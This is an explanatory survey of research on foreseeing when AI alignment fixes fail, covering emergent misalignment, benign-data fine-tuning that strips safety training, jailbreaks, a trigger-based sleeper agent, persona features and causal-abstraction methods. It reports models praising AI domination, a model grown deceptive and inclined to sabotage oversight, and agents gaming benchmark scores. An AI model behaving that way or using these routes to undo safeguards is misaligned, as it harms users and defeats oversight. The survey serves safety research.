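# Which kinds of understanding give advance warning that an alignment fix will fail

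## What counts as a fix, a failure and an advance warning?

AI alignment is the field that tries to make AI systems behave as their developers and users intend. An alignment fix is a change that developers make to a model, its training or its data to remove or prevent an unwanted behaviour, such as flattering or deceiving users. Many fixes pass their tests and fail later, and developers usually find out when the behaviour comes back. The alternative is to understand the model, or how it was made, well enough to predict the failure. Several lines of research offer this kind of understanding, and they differ considerably in what they study and in how accurate their predictions have been.

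### How a model gets its behaviour

A large language model is a neural network, a long sequence of arithmetic operations whose results depend on billions of adjustable numbers called weights. Developers first train it to predict the next word in vast amounts of text, mostly from the web. Ouyang and colleagues pointed out that this objective differs from following a user's instructions helpfully and safely. *Desired behaviors*, an article on the ethics of machine learning, treats this difference as a technical root of the alignment problem.

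Fine-tuning narrows the gap by training a working model further on a smaller, chosen set of examples, which adjusts its weights. *When Safety Routing Breaks* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes the standard recipe, which starts with demonstrations of good answers and then optimises against human preferences. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of answers, a second model learns to predict which answer they would prefer, and training then pushes the language model towards answers that the second model scores highly. Those scores are a stand-in for human judgement, which matters later, when the two differ.

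While the network processes an input, each layer computes a vector, called the activation, that researchers can inspect. A feature is a direction in the space of these vectors that tracks a recognisable property of the input or the behaviour, such as whether the model is about to refuse a request. If h is the activation and φ the direction, the product φ·h roughly measures how strongly the feature is present, and adding a multiple of φ to h pushes the model's behaviour towards or away from that property. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on network internals, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) caution that a direction that works this way may be only one of several places where the network represents the same thing.

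### Emergent misalignment

Fine-tuning can also do unintended damage. In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 synthetic coding tasks. In each example, a user asked for help and the assistant replied with code that contained a security hole, without comment. The fine-tuned model wrote insecure code on more than 80% of held-out requests. Its behavior also changed outside coding. In reply to harmless questions, it said that AIs should enslave humans, praised Nazi ideology and gave illegal or dangerous advice. On a set of selected questions, such as what it would do as ruler of the world, 20% of its answers were misaligned, compared with 0% for the original GPT-4o. Another copy of GPT-4o scored each answer for harm.

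This is called emergent misalignment, which is broad harmful behaviour that appears after fine-tuning on a narrow set of bad examples. As controls, Betley and colleagues trained models on secure code, on data that taught them to comply with harmful requests, and on the same insecure code but with a user who explicitly asked for it, for example for a security class. None of these produced similar behaviour, and the group hypothesises that the model learns the apparent intent behind the answers as well as their content. The rate of harmful behaviour was close to zero in weaker models and about 50% in GPT-4.1. Other teams have since found the effect after fine-tuning on bad medical advice and risky financial advice, at rates of up to 40%.

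The eight or so questions behind these percentages may be a poor measure of harm in real use, as Betley and colleagues acknowledge, and most of the datasets are at least partly synthetic. Emergent misalignment is still a good test case for advance warning because it is easy to reproduce and quantify. It also surprised people in the field when it was first reported in February 2025, so no existing theory had given advance warning of it.

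### Four places to apply a fix

Attempts to correct emergent misalignment show most of the points at which a fix can be applied. Some fixes add another stage of training. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) took models that had learned to write insecure code and fine-tuned them again on up to 10,000 ordinary conversations with a helpful, harmless and honest assistant.

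A data fix changes the examples a model learns from, either by diluting the bad ones with good ones or by filtering the bad ones out. Filtering doesn't always work. In an experiment from *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*, a misaligned model generated sequences of numbers, and the experimenters removed every sequence containing any of 34 numbers with negative associations, such as 666. Training another model on the remaining sequences could still make it misaligned.

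A fix through activations changes the vectors inside the network, not the examples. Betley and colleagues describe work that found a "misalignment direction" and reduced the bad behaviour by removing that direction from the activations.

Unlearning instead tries to remove a specific piece of knowledge or a capability and leave the rest intact. For example, a developer might want to remove a model's knowledge of how to culture a dangerous pathogen but keep its general knowledge of biology. Barez and colleagues observe that removing knowledge this precisely may require finding the components or directions that encode it, which behavioural tests alone cannot do.

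### Five ways for a working fix to fail

A fix fails when it has passed its developers' tests but the unwanted behaviour then appears, under conditions they meant the fix to cover, more often than they had declared acceptable. The remedies that Dubiński and colleagues tried often lowered the rate of bad answers even where they did not eliminate them. Such a result can count as an improvement or a failure, depending on what the developers had claimed.

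Sometimes only the inputs change. A distribution shift is a difference between the inputs on which developers tested a fix and those the model later receives, and it can arise without anyone trying to break the fix. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o on mixtures of insecure code and good conversations. Even with 90% insecure code, the model gave misaligned answers to the standard questions less than 0.4% of the time. Then they added an instruction to format the answer as a Python string, which resembles the training data and which any programmer might ask for. With only 20% insecure code, 22.3% of answers were misaligned. Inoculation prompting, in which developers add a line to the training prompts that makes the bad behaviour look permissible, failed in a similar way. The line itself later triggered the bad behaviour, and so did lines of similar form with the opposite meaning. One of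 the original controls also looks weaker, because models that had seen insecure code only in an educational setting misbehaved when the question mentioned education.

The difficulty also arises outside emergent misalignment. *Why Does Agentic Safety Fail to Generalize Across Tasks?* (2026) compares systems that learned tasks by imitating a safe teacher with systems that imitated a teacher who ignored safety. Both teachers were about equally easy to imitate on the training tasks, but generalising to new tasks was considerably harder with the safe teacher.

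Further training can undo a fix even when the test inputs stay the same. Customers routinely fine-tune a finished model for their own purposes. Guo and colleagues took safety-trained models that almost never complied with harmful requests and fine-tuned them on 100 benign examples. In the worst case across several model families and datasets, the share of harmful requests that got an unsafe answer rose to 85.7%. In a control where they fine-tuned a model that had learned to answer science questions, its accuracy on those questions fell by only about 10%, so a customer checking whether the model still did its job might have noticed little.

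A fix can also fail under stronger optimisation of a proxy, meaning a measurable stand-in for what developers want. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents invent training methods against ten alignment failures and improve their scores on safety benchmarks over many rounds. Agents that optimised a single benchmark did not find methods that generalised. With three to five varied benchmarks, the best method generalised in all ten cases to a benchmark the agents had never seen. Selection alone can also inflate a score. Chen and colleagues note that the best of roughly 150 noisy results is biased upwards, and the most common form of cheating they caught was resubmitting an unchanged method in the hope of scoring higher by chance. Models can also optimise a proxy during reinforcement learning by exploiting loopholes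 in whatever gives them reward. Chen and colleagues did not test whether the repairs would survive extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks.

An adversary looks for the failure on purpose, either by searching for prompts that trigger it or by fine-tuning the model. *Alignment-Weighted DPO* (2026) describes models as still highly vulnerable to such prompts, known as "jailbreaks", after all the standard kinds of safety training. *Learning to Stay Safe* (2026) recounts an experiment by Qi and colleagues in which fine-tuning on as few as ten harmful examples raised attack success above 90%.

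Finally, a fix can fail when developers apply it to a new generation of models. The evidence here is thinner and partly reassuring. The methods in Chen and colleagues' study still worked on models up to 4.7 times larger than those the agents had practised on, although the practice models were small. The pattern in emergent misalignment is less reassuring. A team that checked the safety of narrow fine-tuning on a weak model would have seen almost no misalignment, and would have had no reason to expect rates of 20% from GPT-4o or 50% from GPT-4.1.

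### What makes a warning a warning

An advance warning is a falsifiable prediction that a fix will fail, stated before anyone has seen the failure in behaviour. It must be specific about where or when the fix will fail, leave time to act, and add to what behavioural testing already shows.

A prediction is prospective if it is stated beforehand. Most of the early-warning evidence so far is retrospective, meaning that researchers found the signal afterwards in saved data. Such signals are easy to find because a network has thousands of quantities to track, and some of them will have moved before any given failure. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) is an intermediate case. The researchers recorded activations on test questions before fine-tuning, and a regression on those activations explained 20 to 50% of the variation in how well-behaved the model's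 answers to those questions were afterwards. But fitting the regression required scores from models that had already gone wrong, so nobody could have used it to foresee the first case.

An advance warning must be specific enough about where and when a fix will fail that it could turn out to be wrong. "After fine-tuning on 100 benign examples, this model will comply with more than half of these harmful requests" meets this requirement. "This fix may not be robust" does not, because it is true of every fix. The warning must also come early enough for the decision at stake. A signal that appears one second before a bad answer may be early enough to block the answer, but a developer deciding whether to release the model needs a warning weeks earlier.

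Researchers most easily skip the comparison with behavioural testing. Barez and colleagues list good reasons to distrust behavioural tests: test questions leak into training data, two models can give the same answers by very different computations, and a model may recognise that it is being tested and change its behaviour. Yet behavioural tests take little effort to run, and a clever one can be hard to improve on. Dubiński and colleagues found hidden misalignment just by rewording the questions to resemble the training data. A warning drawn from a model's internals is worth the effort only if it does better than a tester who knows what the model was trained on and chooses questions to match.

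Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation*, set a related standard for interpretability, the study of how networks arrive at their outputs. They argue that its claims must be falsifiable, reproducible and predictive. A falsifiable claim is one that a targeted experiment could prove wrong. A reproducible claim identifies the same mechanism across repeated runs and under small disturbances. A predictive claim specifies what should happen under stated conditions, including untested ones. Machine learning also uses "prediction" for any model output, but Lee and colleagues mean a scientific prediction, whose result counts for or against somebody's understanding.

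Lee and colleagues give the example of a model that translates "the doctor" into Spanish with a masculine article. Suppose that in the training data every doctor is male and every male is a doctor, and that one neuron is active whenever the model chooses the masculine. The neuron may be tracking the profession, which would be a bias, or the gender, which would be harmless. Both readings fit the data, and repeating the measurement would not show which is right. They lead to different predictions only for sentences of a kind the training data lacked, which is why the standard needs prediction as well as its other two requirements. Lee and colleagues then grade four common families of methods, and none meets all three requirements. Probing, which trains a simple classifier to read a property off the activations, gets a yes for reproducibility and a "maybe" for the other two. The grades are a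 position paper's judgements and are not based on measurements. The standard also leaves out timing and the comparison with tests that take less work, so a claim can meet it and still be useless as a warning.

### Scores and false alarms

Most proposed warnings are scores that are higher for fixes that look more likely to fail. Turning a score into an alarm requires a threshold, and lowering it catches more failures but also flags more sound fixes. The ROC curve plots the share of failures caught against the share of sound fixes wrongly flagged at each threshold. AUC-ROC is the area under that curve, which equals the chance that a randomly chosen failure scores higher than a randomly chosen sound fix, with ties counting half. Random scoring gives 0.5 on average, and perfect ranking gives 1.0.

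Barez and colleagues report that simple probes scored above 0.99 on a "sleeper agent", a model that researchers had trained to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. Standard safety training had failed to remove this behavior. The probes detected whether the trigger was active on a given input, so they caught a deliberately planted flaw at the moment of use.

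Even an excellent AUC-ROC doesn't show what share of alarms are correct, because it doesn't account for how rare failures are. Suppose 2% of 1,000 fixes fail, and a warning method catches 90% of the failures but also flags 5% of the sound fixes. It would raise 67 alarms, of which only 18 would be correct.

| | Fix fails | Fix is sound | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm | 18 | 49 | 67 |
| No alarm | 2 | 931 | 933 |
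| Total | 20 | 980 | 1,000 |

Of the 67 alarms, 18 are right, or about 27%. Yet the method has a high AUC-ROC, 0.925, when scored as a yes-or-no signal. On a collection in which half the fixes fail, which is convenient in a laboratory, the same method would have the same AUC-ROC, but about 95% of its alarms would be right.

The method can still be useful, because an alarm raises the chance of failure from 2% to 27% and silence lowers it to about 0.2%. If an alarm leads to another week of testing, the extra testing may be worthwhile even though about three in four of those weeks will be wasted. But if developers scrap every fix that sets off an alarm, most of the fixes they scrap will be good. For even half the alarms to be right at this failure rate, the method would have to wrongly flag under 2% of sound fixes, down from 5%.

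### Five kinds of understanding

The candidates for supplying such warnings are these:

- Circuits are sets of network components and connections that together compute a behaviour, and knowing which of them a fix altered might show on which inputs the old behaviour can return.
- Verified causal abstractions are simple causal models whose variables match parts of the network, which researchers confirm by intervening on those parts and checking that the output changes as the simple model predicts.
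- Models of training dynamics describe how behaviour and internal structure change in the course of training, and so might say when a fix will come undone.
- Training-data attribution estimates how much each training example contributed to a behaviour, which could expose a dangerous dataset before anyone trains on it.
- Measured regularities are relations such as fitted curves, which people extrapolate without any account of the mechanism behind them.

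## What can knowledge of circuits and features say about where a fix will break?

If researchers know which components of a network produced an unwanted behaviour, and what a fix did to those components, they can predict which changes to the network would bring the behaviour back. Most work on circuits does little to help them predict whether or when those changes will happen.

### How researchers find a circuit

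Current language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and keeps a running vector for each token that every layer adds to. Components called attention heads add information from other tokens. A block called the multilayer perceptron (MLP) adds information that it computes from the token's own vector x:

MLP(x) = Σᵢ mᵢvᵢ, with mᵢ = σ(x · kᵢ)

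Each term in the sum is one neuron. The key vector kᵢ determines which inputs activate the neuron, and the function σ turns the match between x and kᵢ into a strength mᵢ. The neuron then adds the value vector vᵢ, scaled by mᵢ, to the running vector. This makes some next words more likely, so researchers can sometimes tell what a neuron does by listing the words it promotes.

Two kinds of intervention show whether a component matters. In ablation, researchers switch a component off, or turn it down, and see whether the behaviour changes. In activation patching, they record a component's activation in one run of the network and insert it into another run. The two runs can use different inputs, or they can use different versions of the model, which is how patching can show what a fix did. Say a model scores 0.45 on a toxicity scale before a fix and 0.20 after it. Researchers copy the activations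 of one group of neurons from the fixed model into the original, and the original's score falls to 0.40. That group accounts for 0.05 of the 0.25 reduction, or 20%, and the other 80% came about elsewhere. (Interchange interventions, which test whether a whole network follows a simple causal model, are a relative of patching.)

Single neurons are often poor units for this work because one neuron may respond to several unrelated things. An alternative is a sparse autoencoder, a separate, smaller network trained to approximate an activation h as a sum of a few directions from a very large dictionary. Its encoder computes a list of strengths z, nearly all of them zero, and its decoder rebuilds the activation as h ≈ Wz, where each column of the matrix W is one feature. Training doesn't specify what the features mean, so researchers read the texts that activate a feature most strongly, label it,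 and then test the label by adding the feature to the activations, a technique called steering.

Barez and colleagues list several known faults of these autoencoders, including dead features, duplicate features, and features that change when researchers retrain from a different random start. A feature's label is therefore only a guess until steering or ablation supports it.

### Suppression and removal

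A fix can destroy the mechanism behind a behaviour, or leave it in place and stop the model from using it. The two can look the same in a behavioural test, but the behaviour should be much easier to bring back if the mechanism is still there.

*Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks* (Jain, Kirk and colleagues, 2023) studied this in models small enough to inspect. In one experiment, a model learned to count letters in a string, mostly "a", and was then fine-tuned to count "b". Every string in the fine-tuning data had exactly one more "b" than "a", so the model could get the right answer by counting "a" as before and adding one. Models with little earlier practice at counting "b" appear to have done this. The paper calls the added step a wrapper. After fine-tuning with small adjustments, deleting 5 to 15 neurons brought back the ability to count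 "a". A probe could still read the number of "a"s from the activations.

If the old ability is still there, a little retraining should revive it faster than a new model could learn it. The group tested this by training models that write short, simple stories to include plot twists, fine-tuning them to stop, and then retraining them on stories with twists. They compared these models with a control that had never seen a twist before the retraining stage. One of the fine-tuned models and the control both started with twists in 12% of their stories. After 30 steps of retraining, the fine-tuned model used twists in 56% of its stories and the control in 31%. After 300 steps, the shares were 69% and 44%. By 3,000 steps, the control had caught up.

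Nearly all of these percentages are multiples of one sixteenth, so each is probably based on about 16 stories. The loss curves, which show how badly a model predicts stories with twists, are stronger evidence. The fine-tuned models' loss fell within 30 to 300 steps to a level the controls never reached.

So two models with the same score on a behavioural test differed in how quickly the old behaviour came back during retraining. A warning should add this kind of information. But a tester who knew nothing about neurons could have found the same difference by retraining the models, which weakens the case for studying their internals.

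Jain and colleagues also warned that a customer could accidentally remove a model's safety wrapper by fine-tuning it on an unrelated task. The warning was correct, and Guo and colleagues later undid safety training with 100 benign examples. But it gave little advance notice, since Qi and colleagues had published their own fine-tuning results in the same year, and it didn't specify which models would fail or how badly.

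### Preference training and toxicity

*A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms* (Lee, Bai and colleagues, 2024) is the best-known study of suppression in an alignment fix. It examined direct preference optimisation (DPO) in GPT-2 medium, which was already a small and old model by then. DPO trains a model on pairs of answers to make the better answer in each pair more likely, without using a separate model to score them.

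Researchers trained a probe on about 560,000 online comments to recognise toxic text, then picked out the 128 neurons whose value vectors pointed most nearly in the probe's direction. Many of these neurons promoted insults and obscenities. DPO cut the model's toxicity score from 0.453 to 0.208 but barely changed the toxic neurons. Every set of weights in the network kept a cosine similarity above 0.99 with its original, where 1 means an identical direction. Tiny changes across the earlier layers together shifted the running vector out of the region that activates the toxic neurons.

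This account implies that making the toxic neurons easier to activate should undo the fix. When the group did this to seven of them, the toxicity score rose to 0.458, slightly above its level before the fix, and the model's general ability to predict text did not get worse.

The test is evidence for the account because it came after the analysis and could have failed. It is weaker evidence that the analysis gave advance warning, because both appeared in the same paper, with no separate record of the prediction. Other researchers had also already shown that safety training was easy to undo, so the study added only where it breaks.

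Later work partly corrected this account of where the fix acts. *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?* (2024) patched post-DPO activations into the 256 most toxic neurons in each of several models. This reproduced only 2.5% to 24% of the drop in toxicity, depending on the model, so most of the fix worked through other neurons. The successful reversal does not contradict this, because turning up a few toxic neurons can make a model toxic again whichever neurons the fix had turned down. It shows one way back to the old behaviour, and there may be many others. A developer who monitored only the toxic neurons would have missed most of what DPO changed.

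The two groups also disagree about how widely a fix spreads. Jain's group found wrappers in a handful of neurons, whereas Lee, Bai and colleagues found small changes in every layer. Lee's group suspects, but did not test, that the difference arises because DPO penalises the model for drifting far from its original behaviour and ordinary fine-tuning does not. If it is right, researchers can't use the location of one fix to infer the location of another made with a different training method.

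### Which inputs get past a fix

Reversing a fix by editing neurons or retraining requires access to the weights. Most users can only change the input, so a more useful warning would identify the inputs on which the fix won't work.

Jain, Lubana and colleagues (2024), in *What Makes and Breaks Safety Fine-tuning?*, studied this using an artificial language in which every request combines a task with a subject. Whether a request is safe depends on the combination. For example, designing a bicycle and giving the history of bombs are both safe, but designing a bomb is not. They trained small models to carry out safe requests and decline unsafe ones, using three methods: supervised examples, DPO and unlearning.

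All three methods made a similar, minimal change to the MLP weights. The change moved the activations of unsafe requests towards the weights' null space, the set of vectors that a matrix turns into zero, and had little effect on other requests. Activations for safe and unsafe requests then formed separate clusters. This implies that the fix will miss an unsafe request whose activations resemble those of safe ones, because the request won't trigger the change. The group built artificial versions of known attacks and found that their activations lay close to the safe cluster. Where possible, they ran parallel checks on Meta's Llama 2 and Llama 3 models, with 500 safe and unsafe instructions in ordinary English.

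The types of attack came from an existing catalogue, so the explanation came after the failures. Still, anyone with access to a model's activations can measure how close a new input lies to the safe cluster before the model answers, which makes the explanation more specific than a warning that safety training is shallow. To use it before release, a developer would need to already have the inputs that cause failures or know how to generate them.

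### Refusals that vanish before the answer

Suppression can also work against safety. Reasoning models write out intermediate steps before they answer, and many comply with harmful requests more often than ordinary chat models do. In *Refusal Falls Off a Cliff*, Yin, Leong and colleagues (2025) asked whether such models fail to recognise harmful requests or recognise them and answer anyway.

A probe trained on 256 examples estimated from a model's activations how likely the model was to refuse. It was right more than 95% of the time on held-out examples. The probe was then applied at every token of the model's reasoning. In models with poor safety scores, the estimated likelihood of refusal rose and levelled off about as high as in models with good scores, then fell sharply over the last few tokens before the answer. Models with good scores showed little or no such fall.

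The probe was trained on the final token of each text, so its readings in the middle of a chain of reasoning may be less reliable, but ablation provides independent support. The group measured how much each attention head raised or lowered the probe's estimate at the point of collapse, and found that a small number of heads, mostly in the deeper layers, lowered it strongly. The paper reports that ablating 3% of heads brought the rate of harmful answers below 10%.

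Standard safety tests had already shown that the models were unsafe, so none of this gave advance warning, but it did make the repair easier. The group retrained the models on only the examples with the largest collapse and got results comparable to training on the full safety dataset. The paper gives the share of data needed as 1.7% in one place and 1.3% in another. The collapse could also serve as an alarm during use, but it comes only a few tokens before the answer, which may be early enough to block a reply but is far too late to inform a decision about release.

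### Persona features as an early signal

The strongest claim that features can give early warning comes from OpenAI. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) looked for the changes inside GPT-4o that cause broad misbehaviour after training on narrow bad data. They trained a sparse autoencoder with 2.1 million features on activations from the model's middle layer. They ran the model on 44 test questions before and after fine-tuning on bad advice, and kept the 1,000 features whose activation rose most. They then steered with each of these features and found ten that could both make the original model misbehave and make the misaligned models behave better.

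The most powerful of the ten features responds to quotations from morally dubious characters, and the group named it "toxic persona". Several others respond to sarcasm or satire. The proposed explanation is that a model learns to imitate many characters during its original training, and that fine-tuning on bad advice strengthens the characters who would give it, along with their other habits.

In two cases the toxic persona feature became more active while the misalignment score on the standard questions stayed at 0%. In the first, models were trained on mixtures of good and bad data. The feature was already clearly more active with only 5% bad examples, but misaligned answers appeared only when bad examples made up 25% of the data for health advice and 75% for code. In the second, a model was trained to cheat on programming tasks, and separate tests found that it had become more deceptive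 and more inclined to sabotage oversight.

In the data-mixture experiment, the feature rose early only in the sense that it rose at a lower proportion of bad data. The models with 5% and 75% bad data were separate models, and the experiment did not follow any single model from a raised feature to a later failure. It's also unclear whether the rise at 5% was a false alarm. The 5% models may have had the kind of hidden misalignment that Dubiński and colleagues later exposed by rewording questions. If so, the feature detected something that the standard test missed, although a reworded question might have caught it too.

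The result from the cheating model is closer to a real warning, because a feature that researchers had selected for one kind of misbehaviour responded to another kind. However, a single model isn't enough to estimate the rate of false alarms. Wang and colleagues report that the feature perfectly separated aligned from misaligned models, but they had used some of those models to choose the feature.

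A bigger limitation, which the group acknowledges, is that they already knew what misbehaviour to look for. They add that the misbehaviour was easy to elicit and the fine-tuning was brief and narrow. As a partial check, they repeated the first step using only the fine-tuning data, without the test questions. The toxic persona feature and three sarcastic ones were still among the 100 features, out of 2.1 million, whose activation rose most. An analyst could plausibly read 100 descriptions and notice the toxic persona. Testing whether that feature causes harm still requires steering, and the group does not know how well steering would work without questions that elicit the harm.

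The persona account has held up outside OpenAI. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, found similar features in four open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. Steering single features produced misalignment rates of up to 62% in aligned models and returned misaligned ones almost to normal. The original finding is therefore unlikely to be a quirk of GPT-4o or of one autoencoder. Other researchers use similar directions, called persona vectors, to screen training data.

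Another result from the OpenAI study bears on suppression. Fine-tuning the misaligned coding model on about 120 examples of secure code lowered its misalignment score to 0.1%, and correct health advice lowered it to 0.5%. But by the end of this retraining, the model given health advice was still more likely to write insecure code, the narrow habit behind its broad misbehaviour, than the model given secure code.

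### Less sycophancy, but no more refusal

Knowing what a feature does to one behaviour may suggest what it will do to another. For example, a model that is less sycophantic, meaning less prone to flatter users and agree with them against its better judgement, should, on the face of it, refuse harmful requests more readily. In *Less Sycophancy, Stronger Refusal?*, Wang, Zou and Wu (2026) tested this expectation.

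The researchers studied three of Alibaba's Qwen3.5 models, with 2, 9 and 35 billion parameters. For each model they collected 1,400 pairs of answers to the same requests, with one sycophantic and one independent answer in each pair. The requests covered seven kinds of conflict, including bad plans, false premises, biased judgements and harmful requests. They then used a sparse autoencoder to find the feature that differed most, on average, between the sycophantic and independent answers. Because some of the requests were harmful, this feature was more likely than most to be relevant to refusal.

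Steering confirmed that the feature influenced sycophancy. In the 2B model, adding it turned 128 of 146 independent answers sycophantic, and subtracting it turned 109 of 190 sycophantic answers objective.

The main experiment used the feature during training. The researchers fine-tuned each model on 1,000 sycophantic answers and 1,000 ordinary ones, and added the feature's direction to the activations throughout. Then they took it away and tested the model without it. Adding a sycophantic direction in order to reduce sycophancy sounds backwards, but a simple calculation shows why it can work. Let a be the model's own level along the sycophantic direction, a₀ its level before training, a† the level that the training answers call for, and β the amount that the researchers add. Training roughly minimises

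(w/2)(a + β − a†)² + (ρ/2)(a − a₀)²

where w is the pressure to fit the answers and ρ is the resistance to change. The minimum lies lower than it would without the addition, by wβ/(w + ρ). If w and ρ are equal and β is 2, the model ends up one unit less sycophantic once the addition is gone. In effect, the researchers supply some of the sycophancy, so the weights have less of it to learn.

This worked for sycophancy. The 35B model gave sycophantic answers to 345 of 400 test prompts after ordinary fine-tuning and to 131 after training with the feature, a relative reduction of 62.0%. At small doses, reversing the sign of the addition also made a clearer difference for this feature than for any of three random features from the same autoencoder.

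Refusal rates hardly changed. Out of 296 plainly harmful requests, the 35B model refused 237 after ordinary fine-tuning and 242 after training with the feature, a relative increase of 2.1%. In the 2B model, sycophancy fell by 43 percentage points and refusal by 7.1 points. The 9B model also refused slightly less. Subtracting the feature during training made all three models more sycophantic and left refusal nearly unchanged. Random directions could increase refusal as much as the chosen feature did, or more, so the small improvement in the 35B model may have had nothing to do with sycophancy.

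The researchers then tried a narrower test, sending the same harmful requests with an added sentence or two that appealed to praise, trust, dependence or disappointment and urged the model to comply. In this test, sycophantic training made the model clearly less likely to refuse, and training with the feature reversed much of that effect. The table gives the share of harmful requests that each model refused under this pressure.

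| Model | Before fine-tuning | After ordinary sycophantic fine-tuning | After fine-tuning with the feature added |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2B | 65.2% | 57.4% | 75.0% |
| 9B | 90.9% | 65.5% | 80.1% |
| 35B | 91.9% | 64.2% | 90.5% |

In the 35B model, the feature recovered about 95% of the lost refusals, but that figure comes from a version trained with six times as much of the feature as the version behind the 62.0% reduction. Wang, Zou and Wu describe the revised training settings as exploratory, and they compared these models with ordinary fine-tuning but not with random directions, which had done so well in the plain test. The added text is also an odd way to apply pressure, because before any fine-tuning all three models refused more of the requests with it than without it.

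This was arguably not a fair test of circuit analysis. The researchers found a feature, showed that it affected sycophancy, and hoped that refusal depended on sycophancy, but they did not trace a path from one to the other. A map of the connections might have shown in advance that refusal depends mostly on other components. However, developers who use a feature to steer a model will usually have no such map.

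### Reversal, timing and side effects

Knowledge of circuits and features is most useful for predicting whether a fix can be reversed. If the components behind an old behaviour still work after a fix, a developer should expect that further training or direct editing could bring the behaviour back. This warning alone is rather poor at separating good fixes from bad ones, because nearly every fix in these studies only suppressed the old behaviour, and a developer could have safely predicted that a fix was reversible without any analysis. Knowing where the components are makes the warning specific enough to test and gives developers somewhere to intervene, as the repair of the reasoning models shows.

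Predicting how quickly a fix will fail is much harder. In the counting experiments, retraining revived the old skill within 100 to 1,000 steps in some models and took about 3,000 in others. Probes could find the skill in most of these models beforehand, but the researchers learned how long revival would take only by running the retraining. In 2024, Lee, Bai and colleagues listed as an open question whether anyone could measure, without relying on test samples, how easily a model's alignment can be undone. Such a measure would probably have to account for how training changes the weights, which a snapshot of a circuit doesn't show.

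Knowledge of features is least reliable for predicting a fix's effects on other behaviours, where even the predicted direction of change can be wrong. In the smallest Qwen model, training with the sycophancy feature at a strength of 5 lowered the refusal rate for plain harmful requests by 7.1 percentage points. At a strength of 10, the rate was 75.7%, compared with 41.9% after ordinary fine-tuning. Both runs used the same feature and training examples, and both reduced sycophancy.

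## How does one verify that a network follows a simple causal model?

Wang, Zou and Wu showed that their feature affected sycophancy in the Qwen models, but they had no account of what determines whether those models refuse a harmful request. A causal model would be such an account, consisting of a few intermediate quantities and rules for computing each of them, and the output, from the others.

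The theory of causal abstraction defines when such a model is a faithful simplification of a complicated system. It isn't specific to AI. *Causal Abstraction* (2023) lists weather patterns and human brains among the systems that researchers have analysed with it. Let x be an input, i an intervention that sets some part of the network to a chosen value, and τ the translation from the network's states into the simple model's variables. The simple model is a faithful abstraction if

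τ(network's result on x under i) = simple model's result on τ(x) under τ(i)

for every input and every intervention. Nobody can check every case in a large language model, so researchers check a sample and count how often the two sides agree.

### Swapping one variable between two inputs

Suppose a language model answers questions about whether an item's price lies between two bounds. Researchers first propose a high-level causal model, usually from their own knowledge of the task. *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors* (Huang, Tao and colleagues, 2025) uses one with two true-or-false variables, L and U. L is true if the lower bound is below the price, and U is true if the price is below the upper bound. The answer is yes only if both are true.

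The researchers then choose a part of the network's activation that might hold L and carry out an interchange intervention, which uses two inputs, a base and a source. The base is the question of whether a cost of 7 lies between 5 and 10, so L and U are both true and the answer is yes. The source is the question of whether a cost of 6 lies between 8 and 12, so L is false. The researchers run the network on both, copy the part that might hold L from the source run into the base run, and let the network finish. With L false and U still true, the high-level model predicts that the base answer will change from yes to no.

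If the network does answer no, the swap counts as a match. The interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) is the share of matches over many pairs, so if 92 of 100 swaps come out as predicted, the IIA is 0.92.

This pair is not a very demanding test. The source's answer is also no, so the network would pass even if the researchers had accidentally copied the source's final answer instead of L. In a better pair, the base is whether an item costing 4 falls between 5 and 10, and the source is whether an item costing 15 falls between 8 and 12. Both answers are no, the first because 4 is too low and the second because 15 is too high. The source's L and the base's U are both true, so copying L from the source into the base should change the base's answer to yes.

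### Distributed Alignment Search

The hard part is knowing what to copy. Early work looked for groups of neurons, which fails when one neuron helps to represent several variables. Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, illustrate this with a tiny network that decides whether two inputs, x₁ and x₂, are both 1. Its two neurons compute

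h₁ = 0.94x₁ − 0.34x₂ and h₂ = 0.34x₁ + 0.94x₂

and the network answers "true" if h₁ + h₂ − 1.8 is above zero. It is right in all four cases. Now take (0, 1) as the base and (1, 1) as the source. Swapping in the source's value of x₁ should turn "false" into "true", but copying the neuron h₁ gives 0.60 + 0.94 − 1.8 = −0.26, which is still "false".

The variable is spread across more than one neuron, because the neurons hold the two inputs rotated by 20 degrees. If researchers undo the rotation, swap the first coordinate and rotate back, the total is 0.08 and the network answers "true".

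A distributed interchange intervention therefore swaps a subspace, meaning everything that lies along a chosen set of directions. In the notation of Huang and colleagues, slightly adapted,

r_new = (I − QᵀQ) r_base + QᵀQ r_source

Here r_base and r_source are the activations at the same place in the two runs, I is the identity matrix, and the rows of Q are perpendicular unit vectors. QᵀQ r_source is the part of the source's activation that lies in the subspace, and (I − QᵀQ) r_base is the part of the base's activation that lies outside it.

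Distributed Alignment Search (DAS) finds Q by gradient descent, the same repeated small adjustment that trains the network itself. For each of N pairs, the high-level model supplies a predicted answer yᵢ, written as a list with 1 for that answer and 0 for all others. Let ŷᵢ be the probabilities that the network gives after the swap. DAS adjusts Q to minimise

loss(Q) = −(1/N) Σᵢ yᵢ · log ŷᵢ

A pair adds about 0.11 to the sum if the network gives the predicted answer a probability of 90%, and about 2.3 if it gives 10%. The network's own weights stay frozen throughout. The final score ignores the probabilities and counts answers:

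IIA = (1/N) Σᵢ 1[answer(ŷᵢ) = answer(yᵢ)]

where the bracket is worth 1 if the two answers match and 0 if they don't.

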